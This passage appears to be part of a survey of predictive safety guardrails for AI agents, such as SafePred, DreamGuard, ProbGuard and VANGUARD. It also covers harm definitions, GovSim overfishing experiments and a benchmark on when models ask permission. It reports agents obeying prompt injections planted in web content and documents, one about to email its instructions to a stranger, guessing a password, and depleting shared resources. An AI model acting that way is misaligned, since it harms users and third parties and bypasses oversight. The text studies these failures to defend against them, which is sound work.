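The short-term forecast covers what will happen on the screen: the editor closes, the commands run, a password prompt appears, the agent types "password" as a guess, and the login probably fails. The long-term forecast covers the effects on the rest of the task and beyond. The guess will probably block the test, and the password could leak if someone saves or logs the commands. Chen and colleagues ask for the long-term effect directly instead of simulating one step after another, because they consider multi-step predictions unreliable.

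The world model next compares both forecasts with the policies and finds that the action violates the policy against arbitrary decisions. The action's risk score of 0.8 exceeds the threshold of 0.7, so SafePred blocks it. SafePred sends the agent an explanation and advises it to run the command but leave the password to the user. The agent rewrites its plan and proposes to wait at the prompt. SafePred gives the new proposal a score of 0 and allows it.

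The agent can also propose several actions at once and choose among those that pass, replanning only if none do. In the tests, it proposed one action at a time.

This forecast is sensible about what will happen on the screen but less convincing about harm, since a wrong password guess reveals little if it leaks. It also omits the most obvious effect on other people, which is that a successful test will stop anyone else with files in `/home` from saving their work.

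### How much the long-term forecasts contributed

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent. OS-Harm contains tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and WASP tests whether instructions planted in web content can hijack an agent. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies and the percentage it completed.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm, complied | OS-Harm, completed | WASP, complied | WASP, completed |
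|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| General safety prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| Policies shown to the agent | 92.0 | 17.0 | 89.3 | 61.9 |
| HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

SafePred did best on every measure. It also helped the agent complete its tasks, which the two methods that rely on prompts alone did not. A language model judged compliance on both benchmarks and task completion on OS-Harm.

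These totals provide little evidence about foresight, however, because Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involve long-term risks, such as insecure code or changes that make later problems harder to detect. The agent complied with the safety policy in all 44 with SafePred and in 41 with either HarmonyGuard or no guardrail, so the evidence that forecasting prevents delayed harm better than a reactive check is a difference of three tasks.

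The paper gives a completion rate of 35% for the long-term tasks, but this is the same as its figure for the whole benchmark. Subtracting the completed short-term tasks from all completed tasks shows that the agent completed 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, compared with 10 without the guardrail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

SafePred also raised the agent's average latency from 78.5 to 232.6, about the same level as with HarmonyGuard, and nearly doubled the number of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

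### Forecasting without writing text

The results for the next three systems also come from the teams that built them. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail designed to be fast enough to check every action, using a world model that makes predictions without generating text. A language model with fixed weights first converts the agent's observations and actions into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size summary at every step, then predicts what that summary will be after the proposed action. Two further networks use this prediction to estimate whether the action is dangerous in itself and whether the run is heading towards danger.

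The second estimate is for cases in which each step looks routine. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. If the first dangerous step in a training run is step $t^{*}$, the network learns to give an earlier step $t$ the score

$$y_t=\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^{*}-t-1}{\rho}\right)$$

provided that $t$ is close enough to $t^{*}$. The constant $\rho$ sets how fast the score falls with distance. With $\rho=2$, the three steps before the dangerous one get 1, 0.61 and 0.37, counting backwards, so the warning grows as the danger approaches.

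DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones on SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data. Judging by these percentages, the test set probably held only a few dozen runs. DreamGuard usually intervened several actions before the first dangerous one. On three other benchmarks, it flagged 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and 10% to 29% of safe ones. Prediction contributed to the results. On one of these three benchmarks, the full system flagged 9.8% of safe runs, while a version that scored the present state instead of the predicted one flagged 25.4%.

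Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on the four benchmarks, where it flagged only 15% to 38% of unsafe runs. This is weak evidence of how well SafePred can perform, because they were testing a competitor and its results depend heavily on the policies it receives. DreamGuard can only allow, hold or block an action, and cannot suggest an alternative.

### Forecasting from counted transitions

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) forecasts with a table of probabilities instead of a language model. Experts decide which facts matter for safety in a setting. In a kitchen, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the room and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of these facts is one state, and the experts mark some states as unsafe. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another. In one example, the robot was in the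 kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on at the next step 31 times, so the estimated probability of that move is about 17%.

These probabilities make it possible to look further ahead than one step. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a robot cooking in the kitchen has an 80% chance of finishing and turning the stove off before it leaves, and a 20% chance of leaving with the stove on. Once it has left, it has a 70% chance of coming back in time and a 30% chance of staying away too long. If $p_K$ is the probability of remaining safe from the kitchen and $p_A$ the same probability once the robot is away, then

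$$p_K=0.8+0.2\,p_A,\qquad p_A=0.7\,p_K$$

The solution is $p_K\approx0.93$ and $p_A\approx0.65$. With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard lets the robot cook but intervenes when the robot walks out, before anything has gone wrong.

In household tests with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, 40.6% of runs were unsafe without the ProbGuard monitor, and 59.4% completed the task. When ProbGuard stopped the agent at a threshold of 0.9, only 2.6% of runs were unsafe, but just 10.4% completed the task. ProbGuard can instead add a warning based on its forecast to the agent's prompt, and the agent can often then find another way to finish. With these warnings, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and 47.7% completed the task.

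Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on driving software in a simulator. At a setting that caused no false alarms, it warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead, though in two of the seven scenarios the warning came less than half a second ahead. The earliest warning came 38.7 seconds ahead, but at a setting with a false-alarm rate of 100%.

ProbGuard learned each table from only 30 recorded runs. According to the paper's own analysis, a formal guarantee of accuracy would require at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks. Even that guarantee would cover only the facts that the experts chose. If they left out whether there is a pot on the stove, ProbGuard gives an empty stove and a pot of hot oil the same probability.

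### Training the forecast and the judgement together

A forecast can be accurate and still useless for safety, for instance if it describes every window that will open and omits the file that will disappear. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, address this by training one model, VANGUARD, on two tasks. In the first, it reads part of a run and summarises what will happen next. In the second, it uses the summary to label the run as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. The reward for a summary $S_k$ is

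$$r_k^{A}=(1-\lambda_A)\,\mathrm{Sim}(S_k,s)+\lambda_A\,u_k$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}(S_k,s)$ measures how closely the summary matches a summary $s$ of what actually followed. The term $u_k$ is the average reward that VANGUARD earns in the second task when it relies on $S_k$, and $\lambda_A$ sets the balance. Suppose $\lambda_A$ is 0.5, the setting that worked best overall. A summary with a similarity of 0.8 and a usefulness of 0.5 then earns 0.65, while one with 0.6 and 0.9 earns 0.75. Training favours the second, which is less complete but leads to better judgements.

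Across four benchmarks, attacks succeeded or agents behaved unsafely in 39.7% of cases without a guard, 23.0% on average with six other guards, and 7.1% with VANGUARD. VANGUARD did not reduce the share of harmless tasks completed on the one benchmark that measured it. Its largest gain was on LPS-Bench, which tests planning over many steps. VANGUARD cut the rate there from 84.2% to 7.5%, while the best competing guard cut it to 32.3%. Part of this advantage may come from VANGUARD's training data, whose categories of agent error draw on the papers that introduced LPS-Bench and one of the other benchmarks.

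Xiong and colleagues then removed parts of the system and averaged the results over three of the benchmarks. With the full system, 7.2% of cases ended badly. This rose to 12.3% when VANGUARD judged without first writing a summary, and to 14.9% when its training had not included forecasting. When they gave VANGUARD a summary of the true future, 5.2% of cases still ended badly, so most of the full system's failures were errors of judgement that a perfect forecast would not have corrected.

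VANGUARD needs evidence from a run to make its forecasts. When it could read only the first quarter of each run, the average rate was 28.0%. It was trained on runs in which a language model simulated the tools and GPT-5.5 wrote the labels, so its forecasts are based on simulated systems.

The four systems differ greatly in what a check costs.

| System | What it predicts | What one check takes |
|---|---|---|
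| SafePred | The next screen and the later effects, in words | 7 to 19 seconds in tests by Lin and colleagues |
| DreamGuard | A numerical summary of the next state | About 25 milliseconds |
| ProbGuard | The probability of never reaching an unsafe state | Under 50 milliseconds for household tasks, about 100 for driving |
| VANGUARD | A summary of the rest of the run, in words | Two passages of generated text |

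### Whose harm the guardrails look for

Each of these systems produces a label or one or two numbers for the action as a whole, not a separate forecast for each affected party. The people who write the policies, label the training data or define the unsafe states therefore decide whose harm counts.

SafePred's published cases mostly concern the user. The policies in these cases require the agent's actions to serve the user's task and forbid it from obeying instructions planted in documents or making arbitrary decisions. In one case the agent was about to email its task instructions to a stranger because of a planted request, and in another it kept clicking the same bookmark button. Both actions scored 0.8. The score indicates that an action breaks a policy, but doesn't measure how much anyone would lose by it.

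Deleting the other team's files on the shared server would serve the task of freeing space. Under these policies, SafePred could correctly predict the team's loss and still approve the deletion, because only violated policies raise the score. An operator could address this by adding a policy about files that other people use. The policy on serving the task counts "unnecessary operations" as deviations. Read literally, that includes asking the other team before deleting anything, so the policy might even discourage consideration for others.

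Xiong and colleagues sort risks by whether they begin with the user, the agent's surroundings or the agent itself. Third parties appear mainly as targets of malicious users, for example in fraud or harassment. When the agent makes a mistake, the person harmed is often the user. In the paper's main example, an agent plans to update a graphics driver so that it can train a model, but the update would break a lighting tool that the agent set up earlier. VANGUARD can connect the update to the tool because both are in the record of the run. If one of the user's colleagues had set up the tool, it might not appear in the record.

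DreamGuard's benchmarks cover data leaks, stolen credentials and unauthorised access, which mainly hurt whoever owns the account or the data. Outsiders get the most protection in ProbGuard's driving tests, because the unsafe states there are collisions and breaches of traffic law. Traffic law already set out drivers' duties to strangers, more precisely than most rules for office work do for office tasks, so Wang, Poskitt and colleagues could translate it into formulas.

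### When an action is harmless until everyone does it

Each of these guardrails monitors a single agent. Suppose an agent on the shared server keeps a spare copy of every file it compresses. One agent's copies take up a gigabyte and cause no problems, but copies from five hundred agents would fill the disk. A guardrail that forecast the effect of each agent's copies separately would flag none of them.

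*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) studies this kind of problem with GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately and then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, and if fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake is finished. If the lake holds $h$ tons and every agent takes $x$, next month's stock is

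$$h'=\min\{100,\;2(h-5x)\}$$

so the stock does not shrink as long as $x\le h/10$. For a full lake, this is 10 tons each. If one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10, the 40 tons left grow back to 80. If all five take 20, nothing is left.

Only the strongest models of the time could sustain the resource, and the best had a survival rate below 54%. One remedy was a *universalization* prompt, based on the question "What if everybody does this?". Before each catch, the agent receives a warning that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount.

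Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing experiment with three runs per model. The table gives the average number of months, out of 12, that the fish lasted.

| Model used by all five agents | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
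| Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |

The effect is large, but the prompt both asks a moral question and states the sustainable catch, so the agents no longer have to work it out. With the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's agents caught 120 tons each over the year, which is the maximum sustainable catch of 10 tons a month. GPT-4o's agents had already kept the fish population from collapsing without the prompt, but they caught only 71 tons each. With it they caught 116, so they benefited from being told the amount. Testing the question without the amount would show the effect of the question alone.

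Curvo and colleagues also tested a version with the same mathematics in which housemates must clear rubbish before the house becomes unlivable. Without any special prompt, nine of the eleven models lasted at least 11 months on average. Most of the models that emptied the lake could therefore sustain a shared resource when the task was described differently, which suggests that arithmetic was not their only difficulty.

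In mixed groups, the harm depended on how many agents overfished. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four running DeepSeek-V3 took too much in the first month but cut back when the others objected, and the fish lasted all year. The fish lasted an average of 6.3 months with two GPT-4o-mini agents and 1 month with three. The harm also depended on which model the other agents ran. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four running GPT-4-turbo was enough to end the fishing after an average of 3.7 months.

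These models are now old, and the strongest of them already managed without the prompt. Researchers still use the game to study how groups of agents govern themselves, as in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

Asking what would happen if everyone did the same makes most sense when others are likely to do the same. Copies of one model with the same instructions are often likely to act alike, so for them the question is close to an ordinary forecast. The question can mislead an agent whose situation is unusual. For example, chaos would result if every agent on a server restarted the database, but that is no reason for the one agent responsible for the database to leave it broken. The agent has to predict which others face the same choice, and its task record may contain nothing about them.

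## From forecast to decision

Even an agent that knows exactly what an action would do needs a rule for turning forecasts into a choice. Two sensible rules can lead to different choices from the same forecast.

Suppose that deleting all the old files on the shared server is worth 10 to the disk cleaner's task, while deleting only its own caches, which are temporary copies it can recreate, is worth 5. Another team needs the old files with probability 0.1 and would lose 60 without them. The agent can also ask the team first, which reduces the value by 2 but reveals whether the team needs them. It then deletes all the old files if the team doesn't need them and only its own caches if it does. The table uses these illustrative numbers to show the value of each option after subtracting any loss to the team.

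| Action | Team doesn't need the files | Team needs the files | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all old files | 10 | −50 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Delete only its own caches | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask first | 8 | 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |

### Four rules on the server

An agent can score each action by its value to the task minus a weight times the expected harm to others. The weight has the same role as a caring coefficient. With a weight of 1, the scores are the expected values in the table. If $p$ is the probability that the team needs the files, deleting everything scores $10-60p$ and asking scores $8-5p$. The agent therefore switches from deleting to asking at about 3.6%, so it deletes everything at 2% and asks at 10%. A higher weight makes it more careful. At 2%, for example, it asks if the weight is above 1.75.

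Another rule is to forbid every action whose chance of harming someone exceeds a threshold, and to take the most useful action that remains. SafePred and ProbGuard both intervene at a threshold, though SafePred applies its threshold to a risk score rather than a probability. Suppose the threshold is 5%. If deleting everything has a 10% chance of harming someone, the agent may not do it, so it asks. If nobody is available to answer, it clears its caches. If the chance of harm is 2%, the threshold allows the deletion, and the agent goes ahead.

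In both cases the threshold leads to the same choice as the weighted sum, but it ignores the size of the loss. If the team stood to lose 6,000 instead of 60, the expected loss at 2% would be 120, and the agent would still delete the files. If the team stood to lose only 1, the agent would refuse at 10%. With the original numbers, the threshold also allows a deletion when the probability is between 3.6% and 5%, although asking has a higher expected value.

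Risks that are acceptable one at a time can also add up. An agent that makes twenty deletions, each with an independent 4% chance of hurting someone, never crosses the threshold but has a 56% chance of hurting someone at least once. Operators may still prefer a threshold because it is easy to check and doesn't require anyone to quantify the loss.

Both rules need a probability. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) mentions two others, from decision theory, for cases where nobody can supply one. *Maximin* chooses the action with the best worst case. The worst result is −50 for deleting everything, 3 for asking and 5 for clearing the caches, so the agent clears the caches. It would make the same choice if the chance of harm were one in a million, because maximin ignores how likely the worst case is.

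*Minimax regret* compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances. If the team needs the files, deleting everything leaves the agent 55 worse off than clearing only its caches. If the team doesn't need them, clearing only the caches falls 5 short of the best result. Asking never falls more than 2 short, so it is the best choice under this rule.

An agent can also follow a fixed rule of asking before it touches anything that may belong to someone else. At 10% this is the best choice. At 2% it lowers expected value by 0.9, which matters little for one folder but a lot for ten thousand. Asking is worthwhile if the answer is expected to improve the decision by more than the 2 that asking subtracts. At 10%, an agent that could learn the answer without that deduction would expect 9.5, compared with 5 for its best option without asking, so the answer is worth 4.5. At 2%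 the answer is worth only 1.1.

| Rule | Choice at 10% | Choice at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract expected harm, with a weight of 1 | Ask | Delete everything |
| Forbid risks above 5% | Ask | Delete everything |
| Best worst case | Clear its caches | Clear its caches |
| Always ask first | Ask | Ask |

The weighted sum and the threshold both depend on an accurate estimate. If the true probability is 10% but the agent believes it is 2%, it deletes the files and expects a value of 8.8, when deleting them is really worth 4 and asking would have been worth 7.5. Maximin and the fixed rule avoid this mistake because they don't use the estimate, but they also can't benefit from an accurate one. Asking requires finding someone who knows the answer, and the user who assigned the cleaning task may not know what the other team needs.

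### Counterfactual harm

The calculation above charges the agent for the team's whole loss. But suppose the disk is failing and has a 50% chance of destroying the folder tonight whatever the agent does. In half of the cases, the team would then have lost its files anyway. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a measure that excludes such losses. It compares how well off a person is after the agent's action $a$ with how well off they would have been if the agent had taken a default action $\bar a$:

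$$h(a,x,y)=\int_{y^*}P\big(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y\big)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $x$ stands for the circumstances, $y$ for what happened, $y^*$ for what would have happened under the default action, and $U$ for the person's utility. The formula averages over what might have happened under the default, counting only the cases in which the person would have been better off. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Before acting, the agent can calculate the expected harm by averaging $h$ over the possible outcomes. If the default is to leave the folder alone, deleting it from the failing disk has an expected harm of $0.1\times0.5\times60=3$, half as much as on a sound disk.

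Richens and colleagues illustrate the measure with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive, but Richens and colleagues observe that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

The measure accounts for this preference. If the default is no treatment, the expected harm of treatment 1 is 0, because everyone who dies after receiving it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of them would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. But 40% of patients survive only because of treatment 2, compared with 30% for treatment 1. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which here is 0.3 for both treatments.

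An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any harm if the benefit increases by the same amount. To make the agent averse to harm, Richens and colleagues give it a different objective:

$$V(a,x,y)=U(a,x,y)-\lambda\,h(a,x,y)$$

With this objective, the agent accepts one more unit of harm only if benefit rises by at least $1+\lambda$ units. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$, so the agent chooses treatment 1 for any positive $\lambda$.

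Survival statistics alone are not enough to calculate the harm figures of 0 and 0.1. A trial would show 20% of patients dying with either treatment and 50% dying without one, which is consistent with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2. Calculating the exact figures requires knowing how each treatment works and, for treatment 2, assuming that the patients it kills were as likely as others to recover untreated. An agent on a server faces the same difficulty, because a record of which files disappeared doesn't show which ones would have survived if the agent had done nothing.

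### Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk

Richens and colleagues use the example of an AI assistant that manages an investment to distinguish the forecast from the decision. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80.

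An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the stake by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return, never makes the clever trade, although the trade can only help her. The trade leaves the variance unchanged, while cancelling the investment removes it, so an assistant with enough risk aversion cancels an investment that Alice wanted. A harm-averse assistant, whose default is to leave the investment alone, never lowers her expected return. It doesn't count ordinary market losses as harm it caused, and it makes the trade if its weight on harm, $\lambda$, is high enough.

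Richens and colleagues also prove a limit on objectives that depend only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, as most rewards in machine learning do. Under mild conditions, for every such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the agent choose a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do less harm and give the user at least as much expected utility. Retraining the agent in the changed environment doesn't fix this if the objective stays the same.

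The theorem proves that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that penalties tuned in one setting will keep their meaning in another. A harm-averse objective keeps its meaning, but the agent needs a correct causal model to calculate it.

An agent may be able to avoid much of the harm it would otherwise cause while giving up little benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their objective to a statistical model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, and used a dose of zero as the default. In this model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%. Raising the dose to the most effective level helped the average patient slightly but greatly increased the harm to patients who did badly.

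### A definition based on causes

A comparison with a default action can miss obvious harm. Suppose the disk cleaner deletes the other team's folder, and a second agent would have deleted it a minute later. The team would have lost its files either way, so the formula gives a harm of zero. Philosophers call this problem *preemption*. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The heart attack harmed him, even though the cannonball would have killed him anyway.

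Their solution relies on a more elaborate test of causation. They hold some of the other facts as they actually were and check whether the outcome would have been different without the event. The cannonball did not kill Batman. With that fact held fixed, he would have lived if he had not had the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. The second agent did not delete the folder, so by the same reasoning the disk cleaner caused the team's loss.

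An action harms someone, on this account, if it meets two conditions:

- The person's utility is below a default utility $d$.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

It *strictly* harms them if, in addition, the alternative would not really have led to something worse.

The default is now a level of well-being instead of an action. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Similarly, a team can expect its project folder to stay where it is, but not files it left in a directory that anyone may empty. The team could lose a week of work if either were deleted, but a designer could reasonably class only deleting the project folder as harm.

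The condition for strict harm matters in an example where an autonomous car detects a stationary vehicle on a highway. The car will hit it within 8 seconds, and the driver, Bob, would have 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because the collision would have been much worse. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered around the vehicle. If he is right and the model includes an alert as an option, the car strictly harmed him. Whether the car strictly harmed Bob therefore depends on which alternatives the designer included, just as an agent's choice depends on which actions it proposes.

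*Quantifying Harm* adds an amount. If the actual outcome has utility $u$ and the alternative outcome has utility $u'$, the harm is

$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,u')-u\}$$

and the measure uses the alternative that makes this largest. For the two treatments, Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at that of a cured patient. Treatment 2 then harms all of the 20% whom it kills, including those whom the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. These are the patients who die after it has no effect (20%) and whom treatment 2 would have cured (80% of those). Both accounts rank treatment 1 as less harmful, but Richens and colleagues put its harm at zero.

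### The dispute over the default

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, so it would have to prefer treating nobody to using treatment 2. That follows if the hospital only minimizes harm. Under the objective of Richens and colleagues, leaving patients untreated scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$, so the hospital prefers to do nothing only if $\lambda$ is above 3. But Richens and colleagues used values of 10 and 100 in their drug example, where they considered a large $\lambda$ appropriate. With either value, a hospital that had only treatment 2 would let half its patients die to avoid killing a fifth of them. The objection is therefore serious for the strongly harm-averse agents that a cautious designer might want.

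Their other main objection concerns a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a severe and very rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor has done no harm by definition, yet the drug plainly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that the default depends on the question being asked. It is no treatment when someone asks whether the drug is harmful, and standard care when they ask whether the doctor was negligent.

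This answer suits an inquiry after the event, when people can ask several questions. It helps less when an agent has to act, because somebody must choose the default before knowing which case will arise.

Richens and colleagues in turn argue that the causal definition finds harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning in a river that two enemy sharpshooters are watching. One will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. But the sharpshooter who was waiting for a rescue did not fire. If that fact stays fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition counts the officer's decision as harmful.

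The step that gave the right answer in the Batman example gives a doubtful one here. Richens and colleagues handle preemption by letting the modeller exclude certain chains of events from the comparison. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom. Neither group has a rule that settles every case without someone's judgement.

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise a different problem, which appears when there are three options. They imagine three ways to handle latent tuberculosis and rank the possible results from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

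| Option | Results | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new option helps at least as many patients as it harms would keep cycling through the three options. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead, which always ranks the options consistently.

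The circle arises because this version of counterfactual harm counts how many people are worse off but not how much worse off they are. Richens and colleagues measure the size of each loss against one default, so every option gets a single score and the scores cannot form a circle. Comparing only expected utilities also has a drawback, since it gives a doctor no reason to prefer treatment 1 to treatment 2.

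### Harm spread over many people

An agent on a shared server usually affects more than one party. Beckers and colleagues show that adding up the harm to each party can lead to a different choice than adding up their utility. In their example, five patients will die unless a hospital takes the organs of Billy, a healthy passer-by. Taking his organs maximizes total utility because it saves five lives and ends one. But if the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody, so a hospital that minimizes harm would not take them.

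A plain sum still doesn't reflect how harm is distributed. A cleaning policy that takes 100 hours a year from one small team has the same total as one that takes an hour a year from each of a hundred teams. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a fixed penalty whenever the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set margin. The designer has to list the groups in advance. If the penalty is large enough, the agent always prefers a policy that singles out none of these groups, when one exists.

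### When several agents cause the harm

Several agents can also cause harm together. Suppose three agents each store one piece of a file, and any two pieces are enough to restore it. If all three delete their pieces to save space, the file is lost. No single agent could have prevented this by keeping its piece, because one piece is not enough to restore the file. If keeping the piece is the default action, the counterfactual harm of each deletion is therefore zero.

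Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, describe three men who push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. They define three kinds of responsibility for an outcome that was not inevitable:

- An agent is *actively* responsible if its actions guaranteed the outcome, whatever the others did.
- An agent is *passively* responsible if it could have prevented the outcome, given what the others did.
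- An agent is *contributively* responsible if it belonged to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the actions of the rest of the group would not have guaranteed it.

Each of the three agents is contributively responsible for losing the file, because its deletion and one other were enough to destroy the file, and that other deletion alone was not. None of them is actively or passively responsible. Parker and colleagues prove that for any outcome that was not inevitable, at least one agent is contributively responsible.

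Before it acts, an agent can use these definitions to check whether anything the others might do would make it responsible. Suppose one of the three agents is considering whether to delete its piece. If exactly one of the others also deletes, the file is lost, and the agent is passively responsible because it could have saved the file. It therefore keeps its piece. If all three reason this way, the file survives without any communication between them. Parker and colleagues prove that a group will achieve any shared goal that was possible from the start if every agent follows a plan that could never make it passively responsible for failure.

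An agent doesn't always have a plan that ensures it won't be responsible for failure. Parker and colleagues give the example of two drivers at a junction who must both cross within two steps but will collide if they move at the same time. If one driver moves in the first step, the other may too. If the driver waits until the second step, the other may do the same, and a driver who never moves fails to cross. Any of these plans could make the driver responsible for failure, so the two need a convention, such as priority to the right, or a way to communicate.

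The method also doesn't use probabilities, so an agent has to guard against every plan the others could follow, however unlikely. This makes the agent about as cautious as maximin. It might never delete a spare copy, because all the other holders could delete theirs. Parker and colleagues propose adding beliefs about what others are likely to do. They outline how existing planning software could carry out the checks, but haven't yet tested whether the method helps with real planning problems.

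### When language models ask first

In the server example, the agent knows the downside of asking a question and how likely the harm is. Language-model agents usually have to judge both from a short instruction and some context. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how ten models do this in 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. In each scenario, the model is given one proposed action and can take it, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

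The benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in a single feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent is about to move a thumbnail to the trash in one scenario and delete it permanently in the other. The table shows how far the share of "act" decisions fell when the feature changed.

| Change | Fall in "act" decisions, in percentage points |
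|---|---|
| The user did not request the action | 78.3 to 100 |
| The action is irreversible | 16.7 to 63.3 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to 65.0 |
| Other people will see the result | −1.7 to 16.7 |

The ranges cover all ten models. Whether the user had requested the action mattered most, and whether other people would see the result hardly mattered. Visibility is the feature closest to effects on third parties, though an action that others can see doesn't necessarily harm them. The evidence for each feature is thin because its 12 pairs cover only three kinds of situation. More than half of the pairs about irreversibility and cost also differed in some other way.

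Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios independently. Their votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8% when the user had not requested the action, so the models were stricter than the students on this point. But the models also acted in 20% to 59% of the scenarios in which most of the students would have stopped first, depending on the model. When Pochampally put the same decisions to the models in five equivalent formats, the share of "act" decisions varied by 4.2 percentage points for the most consistent model and 52.5 for the least consistent.

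Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools. All ten models asked the user less often than when they were judging a proposed action, although every task offered a way to ask. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had agreed with the students most often, asked in 47.5% of its judgements but 4.2% of its tasks. The reason for the drop is unclear, because the tasks also did not show a proposed action or mention permission, and they used a different response format. Still, the drop is a reason not to use a model's answers about hypothetical actions to predict how often it will ask on a real server.

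A question helps only if the answer resolves the agent's uncertainty. After asking a simple permission question and receiving a standard "yes", a model acted 97.5% of the time. After asking about timing, which a "yes" doesn't answer, it acted only a third of the time. The model asked all these questions of the user. On the shared server, the user's approval would authorize the deletion but wouldn't reveal whether the other team needs the files.

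The models did much better with a written rule. Pochampally gave three of them explicit policies that determined the right decision, and they chose correctly between acting and asking in 97.3% to 100% of cases, averaged over the two kinds of case. Their few mistakes were unnecessary questions. Most of these cases were synthetic, and real situations are rarely so clear. But an operator who knows which files matter can tell the agent to ask the owner before deleting anything another team has opened in the past month. The agent then doesn't have to estimate the probability of harm for those files.

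## How accurate the forecasts are and whether agents use them

Where no written rule fits, an agent has to rely on its forecasts. The teams behind SafePred and similar guardrails mostly measured whether agents behaved more safely with a guardrail than without one. An improvement could mean that the forecasts were right and the agent acted on them, or that the guardrail stopped the agent so often that it had little opportunity to do damage. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by testing how agents receive forecasts, how often the forecasts are right, and whether their content changes what agents do.

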